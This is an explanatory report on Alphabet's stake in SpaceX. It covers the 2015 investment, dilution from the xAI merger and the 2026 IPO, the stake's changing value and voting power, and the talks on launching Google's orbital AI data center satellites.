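# Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and the talks on launching Google's orbital data centers

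## Who are Google and SpaceX, and what is an orbital data center?

Google owns part of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002 and still runs. Google paid $900 million for its shares in 2015. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was in talks to buy rocket launches from SpaceX. Google wants to launch satellites carrying AI chips, which it hopes will one day do some of the work of data centers on the ground. SpaceX is also a competitor. It plans similar satellites and has owned xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, since February 2026.

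Google is the main subsidiary of Alphabet, the publicly traded parent company that publishes the accounts. Google does nearly all of its AI work in-house. Its researchers train Gemini, the family of models behind its chatbot and its AI products for businesses. Its engineers design their own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), while much of the industry buys graphics chips (GPUs) from Nvidia. TPUs already run in Google's data centers on Earth (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google also has a cloud business, which rents computing power and sells AI services to other companies. However, Google does not always have enough chips. In June 2026, it agreed to rent some from SpaceX as "bridge capacity" to meet surging demand for its Gemini Enterprise product, The Next Web reported.

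### What SpaceX sells

The oldest of SpaceX's three businesses is launching things into space. Its standard rocket, the Falcon 9, can lift about 23 metric tons to low Earth orbit if SpaceX does not recover the booster, the large first stage. Usually the booster lands and flies again, and SpaceX has used one as many as 34 times. The Falcon Heavy can lift about 64 tons. These figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on June 1, 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. SpaceX also states there that it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit worldwide in every year since 2023. Much of that mass is its own satellites, so the figure overstates its share of the market for paying customers, but a company that wants to put a lot of hardware in orbit still has few launch companies to choose from.

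Starship, the rocket that matters most for SpaceX's plans, is designed to be fully reusable and to lift 100 tons at a time. It had made 12 test flights by May 2026 but, as of that filing, had yet to carry a payload to orbit. SpaceX expected it to start delivering payloads in the second half of the year.

Starlink, the second business, sells internet access by satellite. At the end of March 2026 it had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and territories. Its roughly 9,600 satellites made up about three quarters of all active maneuverable satellites. The third business is AI, which came with xAI. It includes the Grok models, the social network X (formerly Twitter) and two very large data center complexes in and around Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX trains Grok there and rents spare capacity to other AI companies.

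The prospectus breaks down the results for 2025 by business. In millions of dollars:

| Business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (launches) | 4,086 | −657 | 3,832 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11,387 | 4,423 | 4,178 |
| AI (Grok, X, data centers) | 3,201 | −6,355 | 12,727 |
| Total | 18,674 | −2,589 | 20,737 |

Capital spending is money spent on lasting equipment such as rockets, satellites and data centers. About 61% of it went to AI, which brought in 17% of the revenue. The other two businesses together made an operating profit of almost $3.8 billion, so the loss for the year came entirely from AI. The launch business would have been profitable too if it had not spent $3 billion developing Starship. After interest, taxes and other items, the company lost more than $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with a profit of $791 million in 2024,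 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Musk’s SpaceX reveals its finances for the first time*.

xAI spent the $12.7 billion in 2025, before SpaceX owned it. The spending appears in SpaceX's accounts because Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX restated its past results as if they had always been one. AI's share of capital spending has grown since the merger. In the first three months of 2026, AI accounted for $7.7 billion of about $10.1 billion.

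### The merger with xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, or $1.25 trillion combined, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Reuters described the deal as the largest merger or acquisition on record and listed Google among Musk's rivals in AI.

Both companies were private, so no market set these prices. Musk also ran both, and Reuters noted that regulators and investors might scrutinize the valuation and conflicts of interest. The last valuations before the deal provide a rough check. Insiders had recently sold SpaceX shares at a price that valued the company at $800 billion, and xAI had been valued at $230 billion in November. At those valuations, xAI would have made up about 22% of the combined company, compared with 20% under the deal. The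 deal was therefore, if anything, slightly better for SpaceX's existing shareholders than one based on the earlier valuations, though those may have been wrong too.

SpaceX paid for xAI mostly in its own stock. xAI shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, though some xAI executives could choose cash. Payment in stock matters to existing SpaceX shareholders, including Google.

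### Stake, dilution and IPO

A stake is the percentage of a company's stock that one holder owns. An investor who owns 6 of a company's 100 shares has a 6% stake. If the company issues new shares to other people, the investor's stake shrinks, which is called dilution. After 20 new shares, for example, the investor still has 6 shares, but out of 120, so the stake is 5%.

Dilution always reduces the investor's percentage of the company, and with it the investor's influence among the shareholders, but it does not necessarily make the investor poorer. If each share was worth $1 and the company used the 20 new shares to buy a business worth $20, the whole company is now worth $120, and the investor's 5% is worth $6, the same as before. The investor loses money only if the business was worth less than the company paid for it.

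The xAI merger diluted SpaceX's earlier shareholders in this way. At the reported values, SpaceX issued about one new share for every four existing ones, somewhat more than in the example. News reports in May 2026 put Google's stake at 6.1%, but that figure is from the end of 2025, before SpaceX issued the new shares.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Before it, usually only selected investors and employees can get the stock, and there is no daily price. In its June 2026 IPO, SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each and raised about $75 billion, the most of any IPO in history, and the shares closed at $160.95 on June 12, their first day of trading (Michigan Public, 2026). An IPO in which the company sells new shares also dilutes earlier holders, though in this case not by much, since $75 billion is about 4% of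 SpaceX's $1.8 trillion valuation after the offering (Fortune, 2026).

On May 4, between the merger and the IPO, SpaceX split its stock, replacing every share with five. Unlike dilution, the split did not change anyone's percentage stake, because every holding grew by the same factor. Share prices from before the split have to be divided by five to be comparable with later ones. In February, Reuters' source expected the merged company to price its shares at about $527, or roughly $105 after adjusting for the split. The IPO price of $135 was therefore about 28% higher.

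### What an orbital data center is

An ordinary data center is a building full of computer chips, with electricity to run them and machinery to cool them. An orbital data center would do the same work on satellites. Each satellite would carry AI chips, solar panels to power them and radiators to get rid of their heat, since space has no air or water to carry it off. The satellites would exchange data with one another and with the ground, so a chip a few hundred kilometers overhead might compute a chatbot's answer to a user's question. In its prospectus, SpaceX singles out inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, as a job that suits such satellites.

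The main attraction is sunlight. A solar panel on the ground produces nothing at night and loses light to clouds and the atmosphere, while a satellite can follow an orbit that keeps it in the sun almost all the time. In such an orbit, a panel can be up to 8 times more productive than on Earth, according to Google's project announcement, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025). SpaceX's figure is more than five times the energy for the same panel area. Both companies have plans to promote, and neither figure accounts for the cost of launching the panel.

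The other argument for orbital data centers is that data centers on Earth are running short of the land and power they need to grow, and power is harder to find than land. SpaceX says in its prospectus that US electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while AI companies want far more than that. A satellite generates its own power, so it does not have to wait for a grid connection.

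The drawback is the weight that has to be launched. SpaceX's goal is to put 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit every year, about a hundred times what its two Colossus complexes provide today. If it can fit 100 kilowatts of computing into each metric ton of satellite, that comes to a million tons a year. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons in total up to March 2026. With Starship carrying its planned 100 tons per flight, a million tons would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. SpaceX intends later versions to carry twice as much, which would halve the number of flights. A far smaller system would still be useful, but the economics of any version depend on cheap and frequent launches. The choice of launch provider therefore matters to a company like Google, which has chips and money but no rockets.

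Orbital data centers pose engineering problems besides launch. Their chips have to survive radiation and extreme temperatures, and no technician is there to replace one that fails. SpaceX says it would test hardware on the ground to weed out weak parts, and route work around whatever breaks later. The Wall Street Journal called the technology unproven and reported that some industry experts doubt it is feasible.

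No orbital data center yet works at commercial scale. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it expects to begin deploying its satellites "as early as 2028", but warns that the effort may never become commercially viable. Such warnings are standard in prospectuses, so this one alone is weak evidence of trouble. The hardware in orbit is better evidence. Google has one prototype satellite carrying four TPUs, launched in October 2026 to test how the chips perform in space, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). By comparison, Google's contract to rent chips from SpaceX on the ground covers about 110,000. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Fox News in November 2025 that orbit would look like a more normal place to build data centers in "a decade or so".

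### Timeline

- 2015: Google invests in SpaceX, and the Google executive Donald Harrison joins its board, according to El Imparcial's *Un alto directivo de Google renuncia al consejo de SpaceX* (2026).
- November 4, 2025: Google announces Project Suncatcher, its research project to run AI chips on satellites.
- February 2, 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- April 2026: A regulatory filing shows that Google held 6.1% of SpaceX at the end of 2025.
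- May 12, 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports that Google and SpaceX are in talks on a launch deal.
- June 5, 2026: SpaceX discloses that Google will rent Nvidia chips from it for $920 million a month, as reported in Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026).
- June 12, 2026: SpaceX shares begin trading after the IPO.
- October 1, 2026: Google's prototype satellite reaches orbit on a SpaceX rocket that it shares with other customers' satellites, as announced by Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*.
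- November 4, 2026: Harrison tells SpaceX that he is leaving its board, according to Nieuws.nl's *SpaceX-bestuurslid vertrekt na Amerikaanse midterms* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: Google announces that its first launch on a large rocket will go to Blue Origin, the space company of Jeff Bezos, with liftoff planned for 2029, according to Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026).

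## How did Google come to own part of SpaceX?

Google became a SpaceX shareholder in January 2015 through a $1 billion funding round. SpaceX announced on January 20 that two new investors, Google and the fund manager Fidelity, would together own "just under 10%" of the company, Berger reported in SpaceNews. A day earlier, the news site The Information had reported that Google had agreed to value SpaceX at more than $10 billion, which is consistent with investors paying $1 billion for slightly less than a tenth of the company.

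SpaceX did not disclose in its announcement how much each of the two investors had contributed. The last note to the accounts in Google's annual report for 2014, signed on February 6, 2015, records that Google invested $900 million in SpaceX on January 20. That leaves $100 million for Fidelity, in line with the Wall Street Journal reporting that VentureBeat (2015) cited. If both investors paid the same price per share, Google got just under 9% of SpaceX and Fidelity about 1%. Google also got a seat on the board. Alphabet was created later in 2015, but SpaceX's filings still name Google LLC as the owner of the shares.

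The $900 million mattered much more to SpaceX than to Google, which took in that much about every five days in 2014, when its revenue was $66 billion. SpaceX relied on income from its Falcon rockets, which launched commercial satellites and carried cargo to the International Space Station for NASA. It did not land a booster after an orbital launch until December 2015.

### What Google wanted in 2015

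Four days before SpaceX confirmed the investment, Musk announced that the company would open a factory in Seattle and build some 4,000 satellites to provide internet access around the world. This plan became Starlink, and much of the press assumed that Google was paying for it. IEEE Spectrum headlined its article *SpaceX Raises $1 Billion from Google and Fidelity for Satellite Internet Project*. Dahl (2015), in *Internet from outer space*, also cited reports that the money was meant to connect remote areas.

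The guess was reasonable because Google earns most of its money from search and advertising, so it gains when more people come online. It had been trying to get more people online for years. It had explored fiber, drones and balloons, according to the market research company CB Insights. GeekWire described the balloon project, Loon, as Google's main bet up to that point. In June 2014 Google had also paid $500 million for Skybox Imaging, a satellite company. It reportedly wanted better pictures for its digital maps first, and perhaps internet access later (Snyder, 2014, *Google buys satellite company Skybox Imaging for $500 million*).

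SpaceX had been looking for a partner and had discussed a joint satellite internet venture with Greg Wyler, a former Google executive who had founded WorldVu Satellites. The talks broke down over who would control the venture. IEEE Spectrum wrote that, with Wyler working separately, SpaceX and Google looked more like allies than rivals in the race to spread internet access.

The companies described the investment more broadly. SpaceX said it would support "space transport, reusability, and satellite manufacturing". Only satellite manufacturing fits the internet plan, and GeekWire took it to refer in part to the new Seattle site. The other two purposes are about rockets. Google's annual report lists the same purposes in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent evidence of what Google intended.

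Despite its headline, eWeek's *Google Invests in SpaceX to Help Spread Web Access to the Unconnected* quotes a Google spokesman whose example was imaging satellites, which "can help people more easily access important information". The spokesman also said the investment would help SpaceX develop new launch technology. Google already owned a maker of imaging satellites, so cheaper launches would have been useful to it whether or not Musk's internet plan worked.

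The deal's structure also fits this broader reading. Google bought shares in SpaceX as a whole, although Musk seemed likely at the time to put the internet project into a separate holding company within SpaceX's structure, according to Advanced Television's *Google puts $1bn into SpaceX* (2015). Starlink became one of SpaceX's own businesses, so Google's shares covered it anyway. Satellite internet was probably a large part of the attraction for Google, judging by the timing, Google's other projects and press reports, but neither company publicly tied the investment to it.

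AI computing in orbit was not a stated purpose of Google's investment. It does not appear in SpaceX's announcement, the Google spokesman's statement or the annual report, and Google did not announce Project Suncatcher until almost eleven years later. But the investment helped pay for the kind of rocket Google's satellites would later need, because orbital data centers depend on cheap launches and SpaceX uses reusable rockets to make launches cheap.

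The deal worked out well as an internet investment. Musk said in 2015 that satellites were a better way for SpaceX to make money than launches. By 2025 the business built around Starlink had almost three times the revenue of the launch business.

### The 2021 agreement on Starlink ground stations

On May 13, 2021, SpaceX announced that Google would work with Starlink to deliver cloud services to businesses. Cloud services are programs and storage hosted in someone else's data center and used over the internet. By then SpaceX had launched more than 1,500 Starlink satellites. A company with a mine or a ship far from any cable could use Starlink to reach these services.

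A Starlink customer's dish sends a signal up to a satellite, which relays it down to a ground station connected to the internet by cable. If the customer uses Google Cloud, the data must then travel from the ground station to a Google data center. Under the agreement, SpaceX would put ground stations on Google's data center properties, according to *SpaceX signs deal with Google Cloud for satellite broadband* (2021), which would nearly eliminate that last leg.

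SpaceX supplied the satellites and ground stations. Google supplied the sites, cloud services and its private high-capacity network to help carry Starlink's traffic, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud and SpaceX partner on Starlink internet service*. The first station was planned for a $600 million Google data center in New Albany, Ohio, that was not yet fully running. Google expected to offer the service in the second half of 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Google Cloud partners with SpaceX to boost Starlink connectivity* (2021).

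The partners also planned to use AI to decide which parts of a dataset to send down to Earth, which would save bandwidth, according to *SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites to connect with Google Cloud systems*. That suggests at least some processing before the data reached the ground. But the agreement was about communications, and filtering data is a much smaller job than running large AI models on satellites.

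Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, also had a Starlink connection, though nobody had announced ground stations next to Microsoft's data centers, according to Mohney's *Google Cloud Connects to SpaceX Starlink*. Microsoft is not among the large shareholders in SpaceX's ownership filings, so a company evidently did not need a big stake to do this kind of business with SpaceX. Google's stake may have helped it get the closer arrangement, but its data centers and network are enough to explain why SpaceX would want that arrangement.

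Neither company has published what the arrangement costs or who pays whom. Money could plausibly flow either way, since SpaceX uses Google's sites and network while Google gains a way to reach customers. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a later version of its prospectus, has a section on dealings since 2023 worth more than $120,000 with directors, executives and holders of more than 5% of its stock. The section lists payments to and from Tesla and several other companies with ties to Musk or other directors, but none involving Google. It mentions Google only in an entry on an August 2020 agreement that gives early investors certain rights to have SpaceX register their shares for public sale.

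Money may still have changed hands. The prospectus names only Musk in its table of holders with more than 5% of a class of voting stock, so SpaceX may not have counted Google among the shareholders whose contracts it had to list. Payments before 2023 would not appear in that list anyway.

### From about 9% to 6.11%

SpaceX did not have to publish its accounts while it was private, but Alaska required it to report every owner with a stake of 5% or more. SpaceX first did so in 2020, and these filings are the source of the 6.1% figure for Alphabet's stake in news reports from May 2026. SpaceX submitted the latest filing on April 11, 2026, more than three months late, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet poised for $100 billion windfall on SpaceX investment*.

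The table's figures for 2020 and 2025 come from Bloomberg, and those for 2021 come from Advanced Television's *Alaska reveals SpaceX structure details* (2022). The 2015 figure is the estimate from the funding round.

| Date | Google | Elon Musk | Founders Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | just under 9% | not available | not available |
| 2020 | 7.64% | 47.11% | 7.77% |
| End of 2021 | 6.99% | 43.08% | 5.76% |
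| End of 2025 | 6.11% | about 40% | below 5% |

Google's percentage stake in SpaceX fell by a fifth between 2020 and the end of 2025, because of dilution, sales of Google's own shares, or both. Sales by other shareholders do not affect it because they do not change the total number of shares.

Bloomberg attributed the decline in both Musk's and Google's ownership to "dilution and secondary share sales". In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder, rather than the company, sells stock to another investor. Bloomberg did not say that Google had sold shares, and Google declined to comment. No filing or news report identifies a sale by Google in these years.

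Google probably sold little or none of its SpaceX stake between the 2020 filing and the end of 2021. Over that period, Google's percentage shrank by 8.5% of its earlier size and Musk's by 8.6%. Issuing about nine new shares for every 100 old ones would explain both declines, since new shares reduce every existing holder's percentage by the same proportion. Google and Musk could both have sold shares in almost the same proportion, but that would be quite a coincidence.

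It is harder to tell whether Google sold shares after 2021. Google's percentage shrank by about 13% and Musk's by only about 7%, but this gap doesn't show that Google sold any. SpaceX has given Musk large awards of stock and options, and any shares he received in those years would have slowed the fall in his percentage. If his decline were a fair measure of dilution, Google would have had to sell about 6% of its shares to end up at 6.11%. The figure of 40% is also rounded. A better test would be to compare the number of shares Google bought in 2015, adjusted for later stock splits, with the 551.2 million that Alphabet reported holding on June 30, 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion* (2026). However, Google's annual report gives only the dollar amount of the 2015 purchase.

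The venture capital firm Founders Fund became SpaceX's first institutional investor in 2008, seven years before Google invested, and in 2020 it still owned slightly more of the company than Google did. By the end of 2021, its percentage stake had fallen by about 26%, three times as much as Google's or Musk's. Dilution alone would have left it with about 7.1% of SpaceX, but it held 5.76%, so it had probably sold around a fifth of its shares or distributed them to its own investors.

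Bloomberg dates Founders Fund's 5.76% stake to December 2023, but Advanced Television had reported the same figure for the end of 2021. The stake is unlikely to have stayed the same to two decimal places for two years while Google's was falling, so the 2023 figure may be an old one carried forward. Founders Fund has since fallen below 5% and no longer appears in the filings, and it too declined to comment.

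Venture capital firms normally have to return money to their investors after a number of years, which gives them a reason to sell even when they expect a company to keep growing. Google invested its own cash, so it had no such deadline. At the end of 2025, it was the only shareholder besides Musk that SpaceX had to disclose in Alaska.

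## How large is the stake, and what is it worth?

Google owns a little over 4% of SpaceX, and its shares were worth about $73 billion on December 4, 2026. News reports from the spring gave higher figures: a 6.1% stake worth $100 billion or more. The 6.1% was correct for the end of 2025, but SpaceX has since issued a lot of new stock.

Alphabet does not state what percentage of SpaceX it currently owns, but it reports how many shares it holds. Dividing SpaceX's market value by its share price gives the approximate total number of shares.

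### The Alaska filing

SpaceX's latest Alaska ownership report listed Alphabet's stake as 6.11%. The figure was already out of date when SpaceX filed the report in April, because SpaceX had merged with xAI more than two months earlier.

Bloomberg pointed this out in its April article and estimated that Google's stake had fallen to roughly 5%. The May reports on the launch talks still used 6.1%, the only official percentage.

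Google may not appear in the next Alaska report. If Google's stake remains below 5%, SpaceX will no longer have to name it there, just as it stopped naming Founders Fund.

### The effect of the merger and the IPO

The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so SpaceX's existing shareholders kept 80%. That would have reduced Google's 6.11% stake to 4.89%, in line with Bloomberg's estimate. The true figure may have been slightly higher, because some xAI executives could take cash instead of new SpaceX shares.

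The IPO diluted Google again. SpaceX gave its banks an option to buy 83.3 million new shares on top of the 555.6 million in the main offering (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). According to Tolomia's *Google disclosed a $94 billion SpaceX stake* (2026), the banks used the option, which raised total proceeds from $75 billion to $86.2 billion. Together, the two sets of new shares made up about 5% of the company after the offering, which would have reduced Google's stake from 4.89% to about 4.6%.

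Google's share count implies a smaller stake. Alphabet reported holding 551.2 million SpaceX shares on June 30. The IPO valued SpaceX at $1.75 trillion, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet's $112 Billion Quarterly Profit Looked Like an AI and Search Victory* (2026). Dividing that by the IPO price of $135 a share gives about 13 billion shares, which makes Google's stake 4.25%. The July market value that Tolomia quoted, $1.52 trillion at $112.13 a share, implies about 13.6 billion shares and a stake of 4.1%.

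| Date | Basis of the estimate | Google's stake |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Alaska filing | 6.11% |
| February 2026 | Values in the xAI merger | 4.9% |
| June 2026 | The same values, plus the IPO shares | 4.6% |
| June 30, 2026 | Google's share count | 4.1% to 4.3% |

The gap between the last two rows probably comes more from how people count SpaceX's shares than from any sale by Google. Valuations of private companies often include shares that employees and executives have a right to receive later, while ownership reports usually cover only shares that already exist. If Google already had its 551.2 million shares at the end of 2025, adjusted for the later stock split, its 6.11% stake means SpaceX had about 9.0 billion shares. The merger price of about $527 a share, or $105 after the split, implies about 9.5 billion. That difference explains around half of the gap. New stock issued to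 employees or for other purchases could explain the rest.

The number of SpaceX shares Alphabet holds is the better basis for an estimate, since Alphabet disclosed it and it reflects any changes up to June 30. SpaceX's total number of shares is less certain, but an error of half a billion would change the estimated stake by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Why some outlets print 5%, 6% or 7%

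Higher percentages still appeared after the IPO. In July, Tolomia put the stake at roughly 6%, dividing its value of $94.1 billion by SpaceX's market value of $1.52 trillion. But the stake was valued at the June 30 share price of $170.86, and SpaceX at the late-July price of $112.13. At the July price, Google's shares were worth about $62 billion, or 4.1% of the company.

*Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO* (Mullick, 2026) puts the stake at roughly 5%. This matches Bloomberg's April estimate, but that estimate was for the period before the IPO. Dividing $94 billion by the $1.75 trillion valuation at the IPO price also gives about 5%, but the dates again don't match.

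A figure of 6% or 7% can also come from counting only Class A shares, the kind that trade on the Nasdaq exchange. SpaceX also has Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and mostly belong to Musk. SpaceX estimated that Musk's Class B shares would carry 81.1% of all votes after the IPO. If Class B is a fraction *b* of all shares and Musk owns all of it, its share of the vote is 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*). Setting this equal to 0.811 gives *b* = 0.30. That leaves about 9.1 billion Class A shares out of 13 billion, and Google would own about 6.1% of them, assuming all its shares are Class A.

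Google's calculated share of Class A rises quickly if people other than Musk own some of the Class B shares. If Musk owned 94% of Class B, for example, there would be more Class B shares and fewer Class A shares, and Google would own about 7% of Class A. That figure can be correct for Class A, the listed stock, but it overstates Google's share of SpaceX as a whole.

### What "roughly $100 billion" means

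Before the IPO, estimating the stake's value meant guessing both Google's percentage and what investors would pay for SpaceX. SpaceX hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion but went public at $1.75 trillion. The table shows what different stakes would be worth at each valuation.

| Google's stake | At $1.75 trillion | At $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 6.11% (before the merger) | $107 billion | $122 billion |
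| 5% (Bloomberg's estimate after the merger) | $88 billion | $100 billion |
| 4.25% (from the share count) | $74 billion | $85 billion |

Bloomberg used a $2 trillion valuation of SpaceX. It calculated that the stake was worth $122 billion based on the Alaska filing and $100 billion after the merger, and put the lower figure in its headline. The "$100 billion windfall" therefore reflects the merger, but not the IPO shares or the lower price.

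The $107 billion figure also rounds to roughly $100 billion, but it applies Google's 6.11% stake in SpaceX from before the xAI acquisition to the $1.75 trillion value of the company including xAI. The calculation therefore counts xAI's value in full but leaves out the shares SpaceX issued to pay for it.

After the IPO, the stake could be valued at a market price instead of estimated. At $170.86 a share, Google's 551.2 million shares were worth $94.2 billion on June 30, as BNN Bloomberg reported in August. This is the most reliable of the figures near $100 billion, but it applies to only one day. The stake reaches $100 billion when the shares trade at about $181, which they did for a while in June. At the record closing price of $211.39 on June 16, it was worth almost $117 billion. By late July it had lost nearly half of that value.

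### When Google can sell

Google could not have sold its $94 billion stake in June, because practically every share was under some restriction. Companies usually have their earlier shareholders agree to a lock-up before an IPO, which stops them from selling for a set period, so that heavy selling does not push down the price in the first months of trading. Alphabet (2026) disclosed in its quarterly report for the period to June 30 that $80.0 billion of its SpaceX shares were under "short-term restrictions on the ability to sell" and another $14.1 billion were under restrictions that last through the third quarter of 2027. The two amounts add up to the value of the whole stake, apart from rounding.

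At the June 30 price, the $80.0 billion corresponds to about 468 million shares and the $14.1 billion to about 83 million, or 15% of the total. Alphabet lists the larger block among its current assets, along with government bonds and other securities it could turn into cash fairly quickly. It lists the smaller block among its long-term assets and did not explain why that block has a longer lock-up.

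Alphabet also gave no end date for the short-term restrictions. SpaceX's general lock-up is due to end on December 8, 2026, when the last held-back shares become tradable after the market closes, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026). Google's larger block will probably be tradable by then, and some of it may have been tradable earlier, since SpaceX released shares in stages. But Google's shares may be on different terms from other holders' shares, since its smaller block is restricted for longer.

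### How the gains enter Alphabet's profits

Changes in the value of Alphabet's SpaceX shares affect its profits even if it sells none of them. Alphabet records these changes as gains or losses when they happen, under "other income (expense), net", a line separate from the profit of its businesses. They are called unrealized because they involve no cash.

While SpaceX was private, its shares had no daily price, so Alphabet kept them on its books at what it had paid. It adjusted that value when it observed a transaction in the same or similar shares or judged that the investment had lost value. SpaceX's tender offers, in which existing shareholders sell stock at a set price, provided such transactions, and one in late 2024 valued the company at about $350 billion. In April 2025, Alphabet reported an $8 billion unrealized gain on a private company it did not name, which was widely understood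 to be SpaceX, according to Fortune (2025).

Since the IPO, Alphabet has valued its stake at the market price at the end of each quarter. It applies no discount for the lock-up, since the value in its accounts matches the full price of all its SpaceX shares. This makes the accounts easier to check, but changes in SpaceX's share price directly affect Alphabet's profits.

In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported a $99.0 billion gain on its investments in other companies' stock, which lifted its net income to $112.1 billion on revenue of only $119.8 billion. Ortutay (2026) credited SpaceX in the headline, *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*. The $98 billion is Alphabet's total other income for the quarter, which combines the stock gain with some smaller items.

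SpaceX cannot have produced the entire gain, because Google's whole stake was worth $94.2 billion at the end of the quarter and Alphabet had already counted much of that as profit in earlier periods. Alphabet did not publish SpaceX's portion, but the merger price allows a rough estimate. If Alphabet had valued its shares at about $105 each before the quarter began, the rise to $170.86 would have added about $36 billion, a little more than a third of the total gain.

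Most of the remainder probably came from the AI company Anthropic, which Benzinga named as the other main source. At the end of June, Alphabet had $124.3 billion of stock in private companies under the accounting method described above, most of it in a single company that it did not name. Alphabet had revalued $87.9 billion of this stock during the quarter. The SpaceX shares were no longer private by then, and Alphabet listed them separately, though Tolomia placed them in this group.

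Under the same accounting, Alphabet reported a loss of $8.7 billion on its stock investments in the third quarter, when SpaceX's share price fell from $170.86 to $150.86, according to *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). The written results did not mention SpaceX, but Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that SpaceX was the main cause of the loss. A $20 fall on 551.2 million shares is a loss of $11 billion, so Alphabet's other stock investments must have gained more than $2 billion in total.

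The loss also lowered Alphabet's tax bill by $1.9 billion, so it reduced net income by less than $7 billion. Net income fell 24% from a year earlier, to $26.5 billion, while the operating profit of Alphabet's businesses rose 30%, to $40.6 billion. The fall in net income was partly due to a $10.7 billion gain that Alphabet had booked on its investments in the same quarter of 2025.

### The value in December 2026

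Alphabet has to list its holdings of US-traded stock every quarter on a form called a 13F. The list for September 30, filed on November 6, includes 555,043,560 SpaceX shares, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026). That is almost 4 million more than three months earlier, an increase of less than 1%. Alphabet did not give a reason for the increase.

All the stock on the list was worth about $88.3 billion, and SpaceX made up about 95% of that at the September 30 share price. Anthropic is not on the list because it was still a private company.

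SpaceX's shares fell from $145.23 in late October to $127.44 on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). They then recovered a little. The percentage change in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) implies a closing price of about $132 on Friday, December 4, slightly below the IPO price.

For each date, the table multiplies the price by the latest share count Alphabet had reported. The October and December figures assume Google has not bought or sold any shares since September 30.

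| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of Google's shares |
|---|---|---|
| June (IPO price) | $135.00 | $74 billion |
| June 16 (record close) | $211.39 | $117 billion |
| June 30 | $170.86 | $94 billion |
| Late July | $112.13 | $62 billion |
| September 30 | $150.86 | $84 billion |
| October 28 | $145.23 | $81 billion |
| December 4 | about $132 | $73 billion |

The stake is therefore worth about 81 times the $900 million that Google paid in 2015, a return of roughly 45% a year. For Alphabet, $73 billion is a lot of money, but not enough to transform the company. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other long-lasting equipment in the third quarter, so the stake would pay for a little over four months of such spending.

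Google would end up with less than $73 billion if it sold its whole stake. It would owe about $16 billion in tax on the gain, at the roughly 22% rate implied by Alphabet's third-quarter figures. Selling more than half a billion shares would probably also push the price down, and the smaller block of shares, now worth about $11 billion, remains under restrictions until the second half of 2027.

If SpaceX's shares end the year at their December 4 price, Alphabet will have to report another pre-tax loss of about $10 billion for the fourth quarter. Alphabet's next list of holdings, as of December 31, is due by mid-February 2027. It would be the first to reflect any shares Google sold after the general lock-up ended.

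## How much say does Google have in SpaceX?

Google has very little formal power over SpaceX. Its shares entitle it to just over 4% of any profits SpaceX pays out but carry about 0.9% of the votes, too few to block any decision. A Google executive sat on SpaceX's board for more than 11 years but resigned in November 2026.

SpaceX has Class A and Class B shares, so a shareholder's voting power doesn't have to match its claim on the profits, as it does at many companies.

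### Google's share of the votes

A Class B share has ten times the votes of a Class A share, but both receive the same amount of any dividend and of whatever is left if the company closes down. In its prospectus of June 3, 2026, SpaceX expected to have about 7.4 billion Class A shares and 5.7 billion Class B shares after the IPO. Including the extra shares that the banks bought, that makes 64.4 billion votes, 88% of them from Class B shares.

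Google's 551.2 million shares are probably all Class A, since Alphabet lists them among its holdings of exchange-traded stock and Class B does not trade. At one vote each, they give Google 0.86% of SpaceX's votes. The slightly larger holding that Alphabet reported for September also works out to 0.86%.

| Holder | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 46% | 82% |
| Google | 4.2% | 0.9% |
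| Everyone else | 50% | 17% |

Musk's figures include 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but has not earned. He keeps one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and founds a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. The other 300 million depend on market value and on building data centers in space, according to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (Ervine, 2026). These unearned shares carry more than 23 times as many votes as Google's stake. Without them, Musk would still have about 78% of the votes.

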